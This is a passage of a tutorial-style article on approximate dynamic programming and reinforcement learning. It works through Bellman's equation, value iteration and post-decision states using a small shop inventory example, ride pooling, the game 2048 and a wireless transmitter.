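# From Bellman's Equation to Q-learning: How Value Function Approximations Produce a Usable Policy

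## The decision problem and Bellman's exact equation

In a sequential decision problem, someone makes a series of decisions, each decision changes the situation for the next one, and chance also affects what happens in between. Examples include restocking a shop, replacing worn machines, releasing water from a reservoir and sending truck drivers to loads. These problems are difficult because the choice with the best immediate result may lead to a bad position later. Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, the mathematical theory of such problems, from about 1950 at the RAND Corporation. Its central equation, now called Bellman's equation, relates the value of a situation to the values of the situations that can follow it. Solving the equation gives the best decision in every situation.

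For most problems of practical size, nobody can solve Bellman's equation exactly because there are too many situations to work through. Researchers have spent decades developing approximate methods instead. Operations researchers tend to call this work approximate dynamic programming, and computer scientists call it reinforcement learning. Its best-known method, Q-learning, learns from observed rewards and transitions, without a description of how the system behaves. All of these methods start from the exact equation.

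### States, decisions and policies

The state of a system is everything known now that matters for future rewards and transitions. A decision, or action, is what somebody chooses in that state, and it can be a single number or a list of thousands. Warren Powell (2009), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming*, completes the description with the new information that arrives after the decision, a transition function that computes the next state from the current state, the decision and the new information, and an objective.

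A policy, unlike a plan, is a rule that gives a decision for every state. Richard Bellman's *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) begins with the traditional way of attacking these problems, which is to list every possible sequence of decisions, work out the return from each, and pick the best. Bellman considered this search uncomfortably large even for a moderate number of stages, and virtually impossible when the outcomes of decisions are random. He proposed instead to find what to do in whatever state arises, since nobody needs to know today what they will order in three weeks. Stuart Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (2002) reprints passages of Bellman's autobiography that describe his surprise at realising that a solution was "a rule telling the decisionmaker what to do".

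The shop example is a very small problem of this kind. A shop sells one product and has room for 2 units. Each morning the shopkeeper counts the stock and may order more, which arrives at once. Any order costs 1 for delivery plus 1 per unit. Customers then ask for a total of 0, 1 or 2 units, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Each unit sold brings in 4, and the shopkeeper loses any further sales when the stock runs out.

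The state is the stock (0, 1 or 2), and the decision is how many units to order. There are three possible orders at stock 0, two at stock 1 and one (order nothing) at stock 2, so the shopkeeper has 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 policies to choose from. Real inventory models differ from this one mostly in size and in the costs they include. For example, the benchmark in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) has room for M units and adds a charge for holding unsold stock.

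| Stock | Order | Expected reward that day | Chance of stock 0 / 1 / 2 next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 / 1/4 / 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 / 1/2 / 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3/4 / 1/4 / 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/4 / 1/2 / 1/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1/4 / 1/2 / 1/4 |

In the fourth row, for example, the shopkeeper has one unit on the shelf and orders nothing. The unit sells if at least one customer comes, which happens with probability 3/4, so the expected reward is 3/4 × 4 = 3. The shelf is therefore empty the next morning with probability 3/4.

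The shop has no closing date, so the plain sum of its rewards would be infinite. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, keeps the sum finite by counting a reward one step later γ times as much, a reward two steps later γ² times as much, and so on. In the shop, γ = 0.8. This discounts future rewards far too steeply for a real business, but it keeps the arithmetic short. Since no row of the table earns more than 4 a day, no state can be worth more than 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20.

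### Bellman's equation

The shopkeeper wants the policy with the largest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is today's reward, r₁ tomorrow's, and so on. The value function V(s) is the largest expected total that any policy can achieve from state s.

Split off today's reward, and the total becomes r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …). The bracket is the same problem again, started one day later from whatever state the shop has moved to. Two facts then do the work. The Markov assumption is that the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and decision, so nothing that happened earlier bears on the bracket. And the best the shopkeeper can get out of the bracket, starting from next state s′, is V(s′) by definition. So a decision a in state s is worth its immediate reward plus γ times the average of V over the states it may lead to, and the shopkeeper should take the decision for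 which this sum is largest:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for decision a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. This is Bellman's equation, which has one line for each state and V on both sides.

Bellman derived the equation from what he called the principle of optimality. Under this principle, whatever the first state and first decision, the remaining decisions must form an optimal policy for the resulting state. When a colleague at RAND objected that the principle was not rigorous, Bellman answered, by his own account in the passages Dreyfus reprinted, "Of course not. It's not even precise." He wanted it to guide intuition. The general formulation in the 1954 paper maximises a function of the final state alone, though some of the worked examples, such as repeatedly dividing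 a resource between two uses, collect a return at every stage. *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) has a reward at every step and a finite list of states with transition probabilities between them. This is the form above without discounting, so the totals grow without limit, and Bellman's theorem in that paper concerns the rate at which they grow.

Once V is known, the policy is to choose, in each state, the decision with the largest bracket. A policy built this way from any table of values, correct or not, is the greedy policy for that table. The bracket is the action value of the decision, which Q-learning estimates directly.

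### Value iteration

Because V appears on both sides, nobody can just read it off. Value iteration guesses it and then repairs the guess:

1. Start with any table of values V₀, for instance all zeros.
2. For every state and every decision, compute r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ(s′) with the current table Vₖ.
3. For each state, write the largest of these numbers into the new table Vₖ₊₁.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the table hardly changes.

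In the shop, starting from zeros, the first round picks the best immediate reward in each state, which gives (1, 3, 4) for stocks 0, 1 and 2. The second round also includes the value of the next state. At stock 0, an order of 2 units earns 1 today and leads to stock 0, 1 or 2 with chances 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The average of the current table's values for those states is 2.75, so the order is worth 1 + 0.8 × 2.75 = 3.2. An order of 1 unit is worth 2.2 and no order 0.8, so the new entry is 3.2. The same calculation gives 4.2 and 6.2 for the other two states. Because the starting table was all zeros, the table after round k holds the best expected total for a shop that will close after k days.

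| Round | Stock 0 | Stock 1 | Stock 2 | Largest error | Guaranteed limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.33 | 13.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9.33 | 10.67 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 7.30 | 8.53 |
| 3 | 4.56 | 5.76 | 7.56 | 5.77 | 6.83 |
| 4 | 5.73 | 6.89 | 8.73 | 4.61 | 5.46 |
| 10 | 9.13 | 10.29 | 12.13 | 1.21 | 1.43 |
| limit | 10.33 | 11.5 | 13.33 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is multiplied by γ every round, and a short proof shows that the error must stay below it. Let U and W be any two tables of values, and let D be the largest gap between them at any state. Suppose that when both are updated, U's update is higher at some state s, and let a be the decision that achieved it. W's update takes a maximum over all decisions, including a, so it is at least as high as W's total for a alone. The gap between the two updates at s is therefore at most the gap between the two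 totals for a. The reward r(s, a) appears in both totals and cancels, which leaves γ times an average of gaps between U and W. That average cannot exceed D, so the updated tables differ at s by at most γD. The same argument with U and W swapped covers the states where W's update is higher.

Mathematicians call an update with this property a contraction. A contraction leaves exactly one table unchanged, so exactly one table satisfies Bellman's equation. From any starting guess, each round of updates multiplies the largest error relative to that table by at most γ.

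The proof concerns a table that solves an equation, but V was defined as the best total any policy can reach. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, shows in two steps that the two are equal. First, no policy can do better than the table's values, even if it randomises or uses the whole history. Because the table takes the maximum over today's decisions, its entry for today's state is at least any policy's expected reward today plus γ times the expected entry for tomorrow's state. The same inequality holds on every later day, so the entry is at least the policy's expected discounted rewards over the first n days plus a remainder that is multiplied by γⁿ and vanishes as n grows. Second, the greedy policy for the table turns each of these inequalities into an equality, so it reaches the table's values exactly.

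The number of rounds needed depends on γ. To cut the error by a factor of 100, Rawat counts 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, 90 at 0.95 and 459 at 0.99. The shop, at 0.8, needs at most 21. The true error is unknown during the computation, so the usual stopping rule, as in the lecture notes *Infinite Horizon Problems* (2020), is based on the change between rounds. The computation stops when no value has changed by more than ε(1 − γ)/(2γ) in the last round, where ε is a chosen tolerance. If the last round changed no value by more than δ, all later rounds together can change any value by at most γδ + γ²δ + … = γδ/(1 − γ), so the rule leaves every value within ε/2 of its true value. With ε = 0.02, the shop stops after round 32.

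The limit, V = (10.33, 11.5, 13.33), determines the shopkeeper's optimal policy. At stock 0, ordering 2 units is worth 10.33, ordering 1 is worth 9.5, and ordering none is worth 8.27. At stock 1, ordering none is worth 11.5 and ordering 1 is worth 11.33. So the optimal policy is to order 2 units when the shelf is empty and none otherwise.

The margin of 0.17 at stock 1 is only the loss from ordering once there and acting optimally afterwards. A shopkeeper who always fills the shelf incurs this loss every time the stock is 1. That policy has values (10, 11, 13), and its value from stock 1 is 0.5 below the optimum.

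The policy also settles much sooner than the values. The greedy policy for the round-2 table is already optimal, although every entry is more than 7 too low. Decisions depend only on differences between the values of possible next states, so adding the same amount to every entry changes no decision. In the shop, most of the error in the early rounds is the same for every entry and therefore doesn't affect the policy.

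Policy iteration is an exact method that uses this. It computes the exact value of one fixed policy by solving a set of linear equations, switches to the greedy policy for those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. If the shop starts with the policy of always filling the shelf, the values are (10, 11, 13). Waiting at stock 1 is then worth 3 + 0.8 × 10.25 = 11.2, more than the 11 from ordering, so the policy switches to waiting there and is optimal after that one change. At γ = 0.9, value iteration needs 44 rounds, while Rawat puts policy iteration at 5 to 8, though each of its rounds takes more work.

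Van Roy (2025), in *Value Iteration*, lecture notes for a course on Markov decision processes, proves that updating states one at a time, in any order, leads to the same limit as long as every state continues to be updated. In one of his examples, a row of states has a large reward at the far end. Updating all the states at once takes as many rounds as there are states, while updating them one at a time using the latest values takes a single sweep.

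### What the exact recursion assumes

The stock alone is a good enough state only because orders arrive at once and each day's demand is independent of the last. If orders took a day to arrive, the shopkeeper would also have to know how many units were on the way, and with stock and incoming units together limited to 2, the three states would become six. If busy days tended to follow busy days, the state would also have to include yesterday's demand. Enlarging the state nearly always makes the Markov assumption hold but also makes the table longer. In Bellman's 1957 machine-repair example, the state lists, for each possible source of trouble, how many items the machine has produced since that part was last inspected.

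The recursion also needs a model, a known description of the transitions and rewards. It computes the best policy for that model, but the result does not show whether the model is correct. In the shop, if the delivery charge were below 0.75 instead of 1, reordering at stock 1 would be the better choice, but a shopkeeper who computed the table with a charge of 1 could not detect the error from the table.

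For Bellman's equation to apply, the objective must be a discounted sum of rewards over time. A shopkeeper who mainly wants to avoid ever running out of cash is not maximizing a sum of daily profits, and would first need to include the cash balance in the state and redefine the reward.

Finally, the states, outcomes and decisions must be few enough to go through one by one. This is easy with one product, because the state is a single whole number, and demand and orders can be too. *Value function approximations (VFAs)*, a web page on these methods, gives inventory as an example of a problem where the equation may be computable. In most real problems, the state, outcome and decision are all vectors.

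### The three curses of dimensionality

Powell (2019), in *Stochastic Optimization and Learning*, writes the exact recursion as nested loops. At each time step, the recursion loops over all states, over all decisions for each state, and over all outcomes of the random information for each decision to take the average. When the state is a vector, the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of components. The same is true of decisions and random information when they are vectors, and together these are called the three curses of dimensionality.

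His own example is a battery connected to a wind farm and the grid. The state has four components (wind energy, grid price, demand and battery charge), and all but the battery charge change at random. The decision consists of five energy flows. If each state component had 101 levels, there would be about 104 million states and 1.03 million random outcomes. Testing one candidate decision in every state would then take about 30 hours per time step at a billion operations a second.

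The shop gets there almost as fast. Suppose it sells n products with the same prices, costs and demand as before, has room for 2 units of each, and pays one delivery charge of 1 however many products the van brings. Because the products share this charge, ordering soap makes it cheaper to add tea, so the shopkeeper can't solve n separate one-product problems. Operations researchers call this the joint replenishment problem. The stock moves as in the multi-item model of *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025): top up to at most the capacity, subtract demand, and never go below zero.

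With n products, there are 3ⁿ possible stock levels, 3ⁿ demand outcomes and, when the shop is empty, 3ⁿ possible orders. One product has six pairs of stock and order, each with three demand outcomes, so each round of value iteration has 18 terms. For n products, each round has 18ⁿ terms.

| Products | States | Terms in one round | Time at a billion terms a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 18 | under a microsecond |
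| 5 | 243 | 1.9 million | 2 milliseconds |
| 10 | 59,049 | 3.6 × 10¹² | 1 hour |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 400 million years |

Even for a small shelf of twenty products, the value table would take about 28 gigabytes. That fits on an ordinary disk, so running time becomes the limit long before storage does. In a similar case from Rawat, with five products, 20 stock levels each and 7,776 possible orders, the table needs only 26 megabytes, but one sweep takes 922 days. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic because it treats every one of the 3.2 million states as a possible successor of every other. If demand for each product took only six values, a sweep would need a little over two days. In other problems, memory runs out first. For a six-dimensional state on a grid, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) puts the table alone at several terabytes.

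As a rule of thumb, enumeration becomes impractical beyond a few dimensions. Powell's slides put the limit at two, and *Backward Approximate Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of his textbook, puts it at three or four. *A Computational Method for Solving the Stochastic Joint Replenishment Problem in High Dimensions* (2025) uses policy iteration to compute exact benchmarks for its test problems with two products.

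In *Multi-Dimensional Maximization and Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1957) distinguished three senses in which a problem may count as solved: someone has proved that a solution exists, has an algorithm for finding it, or has an algorithm that gives an accurate answer in a reasonable time. Only the third fully satisfied him. He thought dynamic programming achieved this when the value function had one variable, but warned that the computation became very much more complicated with two or more.

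A better general-purpose algorithm will not close the gap. Rawat describes a theorem that Chow and Tsitsiklis proved in 1989 for problems with continuous states and decisions, where rewards and transition densities vary at a limited rate. Even under a helpful extra condition, any deterministic method needs, in the worst case, a number of evaluations that grows like 1/((1 − γ)ε) raised to the power of twice the number of state dimensions plus the number of decision dimensions, where ε is the permitted error. With two state dimensions, one decision dimension, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is 10¹⁵ evaluations, up to a constant factor. Simple grids already achieve this rate. Random sampling avoids this growth for some problems with a finite list of decisions, as Rust showed in 1997, but Bray showed in 2022 that nearly all the state variables in such problems must behave almost like independent random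 draws.

Exploiting special structure is the more promising approach. Van Roy works through a problem in which the state x can be any real number, the next state is a linear function of the state and decision plus noise, and the reward is a negative quadratic in both. Every table that value iteration produces is then a constant plus a multiple of x², so each round only requires updating one coefficient, even though there are infinitely many states. Although the table grows exponentially, a formula can sometimes replace it. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) were already trying polynomials for this purpose.

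A compact formula for V would deal with the state curse but leave the other two. Even if the owner of the twenty-product shop knew the exact value of every state, she would have to compare 3.5 billion possible orders, averaging each over 3.5 billion demand outcomes, to choose a single morning's order for an empty shop by enumeration. That is 1.2 × 10¹⁹ terms, which would take nearly four centuries to compute at a billion terms a second.

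## Taking the expectation out of the decision: post-decision states

The owner of the twenty-product shop needs nearly four centuries to choose one order because Bellman's equation puts the maximum over decisions outside the average over chance. She therefore has to compute a separate average over demand for every order she compares.

She can't simply swap the maximum and the average, because taking the maximum separately for each possible demand would mean choosing the order after the day's customers had come. In the one-product shop, that would put the value of an empty shelf at 10.52 instead of 10.33, because she would order nothing on a day without customers and one unit on a day with one customer. The extra 0.18 is what knowing one day's demand in advance would be worth to her.

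The nesting is even more awkward when the decision is a long vector. A solver, a program that searches for the best values of many variables at once, can choose thousands of order quantities, but it needs an explicit objective, and one that includes billions of demand outcomes is too long to write down. The usual solution is to start the recursion at a different point in the day.

### Splitting each step in two

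*A Neuro-Dynamic Programming Approach to Retailer Inventory Management* (Van Roy, Bertsekas and colleagues, 1997) models a warehouse and its stores with two states per day. The manager sees the pre-decision state and then places the orders. The post-decision state is the situation after the orders are placed and before customers arrive. The orders determine the post-decision state with no randomness, and random demand then moves the system to the next pre-decision state without another decision. In a decision tree, pre-decision states are decision nodes and post-decision states are chance nodes.

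In the shop, the post-decision state y is the number of units on the shelf after the van has left, so y = stock + order. Write f(s, a) for the post-decision state that decision a produces in state s, and c(s, a) for the part of the reward that is already certain at that moment, which in the shop is minus the cost of the order. The post-decision value W(y) is what the shopkeeper can expect from y onward. Two equations connect it to the ordinary value function:

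W(y) = E[ reward after the decision + γ V(next state) ]

V(s) = maxₐ [ c(s, a) + W(f(s, a)) ]

The average E runs over the random event that follows y. The second equation contains no randomness at all. Putting it into the first gives an equation in W alone, in which r′ is the reward that arrives after the decision and s′ is the next state:

W(y) = E[ r′ + γ maxₐ ( c(s′, a) + W(f(s′, a)) ) ]

The maximum is now inside the average, which is valid because it is taken over tomorrow's order, and the shopkeeper places that order after seeing today's demand. The contraction argument for value iteration still applies, so repeated updates from any starting table converge to the one correct W. Starting from zeros, the first round gives (0, 3, 4) for y = 0, 1, 2 and the second gives (0.8, 4.2, 6.2). The limit is in the last column below.

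| Units on the shelf after ordering (y) | Expected sales revenue | Expected V next morning | W(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.33 | 8.27 |
| 1 | 3 | 10.63 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 11.67 | 13.33 |

In the last row, for example, W(2) = 4 + 0.8 × 11.67 = 13.33. To choose an order, the shopkeeper only subtracts its cost from W. With an empty shelf, ordering nothing is worth 8.27, one unit is worth 11.5 − 2 = 9.5, and two are worth 13.33 − 3 = 10.33. With one unit in stock, waiting is worth 11.5 and ordering is worth 13.33 − 2 = 11.33. The full Bellman equation gave the same values. The three numbers in the last column replace the six action values, since each action value is the certain reward c(s, a) plus one of them. As Van Roy and colleagues pointed out, an optimal policy needs only the values of post-decision states, so there is no need to store V.

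The saving grows with the number of products. In the one-product shop, a round of updates now averages three demand outcomes for each of three shelf levels, so it has 9 terms instead of 18. With n products, it has 9ⁿ terms instead of 18ⁿ, plus 6ⁿ simple sums for the maxima. At a billion terms a second, a round for ten products takes 3.5 seconds instead of an hour. A round for twenty products still takes nearly 400 years, down from 400 million.

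If the owner already had W for all twenty products, she could choose the order for an empty shop in 3.5 seconds, since each of the 3.5 billion orders would need one subtraction and no averaging. She would have done the averaging ahead of time, once for each shelf, when she computed W.

Putting the maximum inside the average also suits simulation. In *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Monotone Value Functions*, Jiang and Powell (2014) present the equations for V, action values and W side by side. They recommend the last two, which have the maximum inside the average, when the transition probabilities are unknown and only experience or a simulator is available. The owner can then draw one day's demand at random, solve the next morning's problem, record the result, and average such results over many days. Given the current table, each result is right on average. With the average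 inside the maximum, she would have to estimate the average separately for every order and then take the largest estimate, which tends to favour an order whose estimate happens to be too high.

### Where the discount factor goes

Powell writes the same split differently, but both versions give the same decisions. His post-decision value is the expected V of the next state, and his decision step is V(s) = max [ reward + γ × post-decision value ]. In the shop example, his post-decision values are in the third column of the table, (10.33, 10.63, 11.67).

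The two formulations differ in what the decision step must contain. Powell's contains the whole day's reward, including expected sales. Unless there is a formula for expected sales, the maximization must again average over demand. Placing the sales in W, as Van Roy and colleagues did with all their costs, avoids that average.

Mixing the two versions gives wrong decisions. If the shopkeeper put W = (8.27, 11.5, 13.33) into Powell's equation, she would count the sales twice. With one unit in stock, waiting would seem to be worth 3 + 0.8 × 11.5 = 12.2 and ordering 2 + 0.8 × 13.33 = 12.67, so she would order when she should wait.

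### Letting a solver choose

Given W, choosing the order no longer involves an average, so it is an ordinary optimisation problem, and operations researchers have spent decades building solvers for those. Trying all 3.5 billion orders one by one would be inefficient, and with forty products it would be infeasible. A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, and an integer programme also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. Powell wrote in 2009 that researchers in approximate dynamic programming and reinforcement learning had overlooked this use of post-decision states, which allows a search over decisions with hundreds or thousands of components.

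Suppose the owner approximates W by a sum of twenty terms, one for each product, so that the solver can handle it. If the van comes, she can then choose the best quantity for each product separately, which takes 60 small calculations for an empty shop. She adds up the best values, subtracts the delivery charge, and compares the total with the value of ordering nothing. The quality of her decision depends on how closely the sum matches the true W, which isn't exactly a sum of separate terms because the products share a delivery charge.

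Dehghan, Cevik and Bodur (2023) applied the method to a harder problem, ride pooling, in which passengers with different trips share a vehicle. Their paper, *An Enhanced Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach to On-demand Ride Pooling*, models an operator who matches a fleet with a batch of new requests every 60 seconds. Each vehicle can take one new request, drive to a busy spot if it is empty, or carry on as before. A vehicle can take a request only if it has enough seats and can meet every passenger's deadline. If 20 vehicles could each serve any of 20 requests, there would be 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair them.

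Their linear programme has one variable for each feasible pairing of a vehicle and an action, which makes 400 variables for those 20 vehicles and 20 requests, plus a few for the other options. The constraints assign exactly one action to each vehicle and at most one vehicle to each request. Unmatched requests leave the system after a minute, so the post-decision state contains only each vehicle's location and the passengers it has agreed to carry.

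Dehghan and colleagues approximate W by a sum over vehicles, with one number for each situation a vehicle can be in. Each pairing leads to a known situation, so its value is a constant, equal to the number for the vehicle's new situation plus 1 if the pairing serves a request. The total is therefore linear in the variables. The constraints are also totally unimodular, which guarantees that every corner of the feasible region has whole-number coordinates. Since a linear programme has an optimal solution at a corner, the operator can find the best whole-number assignment without the slower integer programming.

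Values can change which vehicle an operator sends. Suppose two empty vehicles could both reach a passenger in time. If not sent, the one downtown can expect to serve 3 more requests today and the one in a suburb 1 more. The trip would leave either vehicle where it can expect to serve 0.8 more. The total for each choice is the current passenger plus the expected later requests of the vehicle sent and the vehicle left waiting. Sending the downtown vehicle gives 1 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.8, and sending the suburban one gives 1 + 0.8 + 3 = 4.8. An operator who counted only the current passenger would be indifferent.

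A sum over vehicles counts ten idle vehicles on one corner as worth ten times as much as one, although the tenth will probably find no passengers. A model that included such effects would no longer be linear and might be too hard for the solver. Van Roy and colleagues, whose value model included squares and products of stock levels, limited the manager of ten stores to 60 candidate decisions a day and evaluated all of them.

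### How to find a post-decision state

Most problems don't come with a post-decision state already marked. It can be found as follows:

1. List the events of one period in the order in which they happen, and find the moment after which only chance acts.
2. Apply the decision to the state as far as that moment.
3. Delete everything that no longer affects later rewards or transitions. In the shop, this is the number of units that were on the shelf before the van came. In ride pooling, it is the unmatched requests.
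4. Take state-decision pairs that lead to the same y and check that they give the same chances for every next state and every later reward. If they don't, y lacks something. Put it back and check again.
5. Count the post-decision states that remain and compare them with the state-decision pairs.

The fourth step determines whether the split is exact. Li and Lee (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control...*, state its main condition as an equation: the probability of the next state given the state and decision must equal its probability given y alone. The procedure always yields a post-decision state because, as Jiang and Powell note, the state-decision pair is itself one, though falling back on the full pair saves nothing.

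This happens when the decision changes the chances of what comes next. Suppose the supplier sends a display stand with every order, and a larger stand with a larger order, and the stand draws in customers that day. Two units on the shelf now sell faster if both have just arrived than if they were left over from yesterday. The shopkeeper therefore has to record the order as well as the stock on the shelf, and the three post-decision states become six, one for each pair of state and decision.

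Other cases fall in between. If the shopkeeper also chose among five prices every morning, and demand depended on the price, there would be 30 state-decision pairs. The post-decision state would be the stock on the shelf together with the price, which makes 15 combinations. The table would still be half as large, but the reduction would come only from the ordering part of the decision, since she would have to average over demand separately for each price.

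Powell also describes a post-decision state built from a forecast. To compute it, one applies the decision and then moves the system forward as if the random event will take its expected value. This works for quantities such as demand or temperature, but not for tic-tac-toe, because an opponent's possible moves have no average. There the natural choice is the board after one's own move and before the opponent's reply. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call this an afterstate in their reinforcement learning textbook, and researchers who work on games mostly use that name.

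### Positions, moves and afterstates in 2048

The puzzle game 2048 has also provided a direct comparison of the three kinds of value. The player slides all the tiles on a 4 × 4 board in one of four directions. When two equal tiles meet, they merge into one tile with their sum, and the player scores that sum. The game then places a 2 (with probability 0.9) or a 4 on a random empty square. The afterstate is the board after the slide but before the new tile appears. Each move leads to one afterstate but to as many as 30 possible next positions.

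In 2014, Szubert and Jaśkowski (2014), in *Temporal Difference Learning of N-Tuple Networks for the Game 2048*, trained programs to play by valuing moves, positions or afterstates:

- The program that valued moves used Q-learning. It kept a separate value model for each direction and picked the direction with the highest value, without calculating what the slide would do to the board.
- The program that valued positions worked out every possible next position for each move and averaged their values.
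- The program that valued afterstates worked out the one afterstate for each move and added its value to the points scored. After each new tile, it chose its next move and shifted the value of the previous afterstate towards the next reward plus the value of the next afterstate. This is a sampled version of the equation for W, with γ = 1.

All three used the same kind of value model, a sum of 17 table entries, each looked up from the tiles on four squares. One model has 860,625 adjustable numbers, and Q-learning needed four of them. Each program trained on 500,000 games, and the authors repeated every run 30 times at each of five learning rates. A game counted as won if the program made a 2048 tile. The results at each program's best learning rate were:

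| What the program valued | Games won | Average score | Processor time for training (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves (Q-learning) | 49.8% | 20,505 | 3,137 |
| Positions | 86.7% | 48,930 | 24,335 |
| Afterstates | 90.6% | 51,321 | 7,968 |

With exact values, all three programs would play equally well, so the differences come from learning and computing. The program that valued afterstates took a third as long as the one that valued positions, because it had no next positions to average over. It also won slightly more often, by a margin larger than chance would explain.

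The gap to Q-learning is harder to interpret, because the other two programs knew the rules for sliding and merging, while Q-learning had to learn their effect from experience, separately for each direction. Q-learning was also still improving when training stopped, and it could have played about two and a half times as many games in the time the afterstate program took. Szubert and Jaśkowski did not know whether it would ever have caught up. According to *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022), Q-learning is not widely used for this game because it needs four times the memory and plays significantly worse.

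Afterstates have since helped to solve a smaller version of the game exactly. Kaneko and Yamashita (2025), in *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3*, computed the optimal value of every reachable position on a 12-square board. A slide never changes the sum of the tiles and a new tile raises it by 2 or 4, so they could work backwards from the largest sum, keeping only the values for a few neighbouring sums in memory. They stored values for the game's 740 billion afterstates rather than its 1.15 trillion reachable positions, since a player can find the best move by looking up at most four afterstates. The computation took a few days on a personal computer. From the most common starting positions, optimal play scores 50,724 points on average.

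### When only part of the dynamics is known

The 2048 programs that valued afterstates never used the probabilities of the new tiles. They needed only a model of what each move does to the board, and they learned the effect of the new tiles from play. In many real systems, the effect of a decision is also easier to model than the random events that follow, because engineers understand their own equipment better than its surroundings.

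Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2010), in *Fast Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient Wireless Communications*, simulated a transmitter that has to save power without letting data wait too long. Each of its 416 states combines the number of packets waiting (0 to 25), one of eight levels of channel quality, and whether the wireless card is on. In every 10-millisecond slot, the transmitter picks one of 110 actions, each of which sets how many packets to send, how many errors to accept, and whether to switch the card on or off. It knows the power each action uses and the chance that a packet gets lost, but not how many new packets will arrive or how the channel will change.

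Here the post-decision state is the situation after the transmission and before new packets arrive, which separates the known part from the unknown part. Because packets can get lost, the known part is random too, so an action can lead to several post-decision states. The transmitter averages W over these states with the known probabilities and learns W from experience. Each update of W at one post-decision state improves the estimates for all the state-action pairs that can lead to it.

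They also use what they call virtual experience. New packet arrivals don't depend on how many packets are already waiting, so the arrivals in one slot show what would have happened at every other buffer level. The transmitter can therefore update all of those post-decision states at once. In simulations, they counted how many slots each method needed before its values stayed within 10% of the optimal ones, weighting each state by how often the optimal policy visits it.

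| Method | Slots needed | Time at 10 ms a slot |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 158,000 | 26 minutes |
| Post-decision learning | 25,100 | 4 minutes |
| Post-decision learning with virtual experience in every slot | 100 | 1 second |

The post-decision methods started from values based on a rough guess about the traffic, which may explain some of their lead. They needed slightly more memory than Q-learning, because the transmitter stored the known cost of all 45,760 state-action pairs as well as the 416 entries of W. The post-decision state also doesn't fix a bad choice of state variables. On recorded video traffic, whose bursts depend on more than the modelled state, a simple rule that switched the card on whenever enough packets were waiting sometimes did better.

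Mastronarde and van der Schaar also argue that the transmitter never needs to try actions that look worse to learn, because its actions don't affect the unknown part. This claim is too strong without virtual experience. Suppose the shopkeeper starts with the correct values for W(0) and W(1) but guesses 9 for W(2), which is 4.33 too low, and updates only the shelf level she had that day. Filling an empty shelf then seems to be worth 9 − 3 = 6, so she never does it and never corrects the guess. She ends up ordering one unit at a time, and her empty shelf is worth 7 instead of 10.33.

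Virtual experience would solve her problem, because she could use each day's demand to work out what she would have sold with two units on the shelf. But she would have to count all the customers, including those who left with nothing. If she had one unit and sold it, she couldn't tell from her sales figures alone whether one customer came or two.

### Post-decision values in predictive control

Chemical plants often use model predictive control. The controller uses a forecast to plan a few steps ahead, applies the first step, and then plans again from the new state. The forecast usually leaves out disturbances, which keeps the calculation fast enough to repeat. Because the plan is short, the controller also needs a terminal cost, which is an estimate of all the costs after the plan ends.

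An ordinary value function is a poor terminal cost here, since the controller would evaluate it at the forecast end point as if the forecast were certain. Li and Lee instead use a post-decision value for the last planned step. This value already includes the average effect of the disturbances that follow, so the controller can account for them without averaging while it plans. They estimate it beforehand from simulated runs with disturbances. If the plan is one step long, the method reduces to the greedy policy for the estimated post-decision values. With longer plans, the controller still ignores disturbances at the steps before the last.

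The method was tested on a simulated reactor in which the controller has to keep a product's concentration on target while the feed concentration drifts at random. Across five random seeds, the learned terminal cost reduced the squared tracking error by an average of 80.5%, with a range of 77% to 86%, compared with the same controller without any terminal cost. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using post-decision values instead of ordinary ones. The improvement could also be smaller on new disturbances, because every round of training used the same disturbances and each new controller was accepted only if it did better on them than the last.

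## Choosing a form for the approximate value function

Post-decision values let the owner choose without averaging, but the twenty-product shop still has 3.5 billion of them, one for each way of filling the shelves. The owner needs a value model, a formula that approximates the true values with far fewer adjustable numbers. Any such model assumes something about the true values, for instance that similar shelves are worth about the same, or that a second bar of soap adds less than the first.

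The shopkeeper has to choose a form for the approximate value function before she can fit its parameters. The one-product shop is a good place to study this choice because she already has the true values, W = (8.27, 11.5, 13.33). If a formula fitted to them still leads to a wrong order, the error comes from the form.

### A full table

A table with one entry per state makes no assumptions about how values vary between states, so it can represent any values exactly. But one state's entry gives no information about neighbouring states, so a simulation has to visit every state many times. George, Powell and Kulkarni (2008), in *Value Function Approximation using Multiple Aggregation for Multiattribute Resource Management*, note that a real application may have millions of states but time for only thousands of observations.

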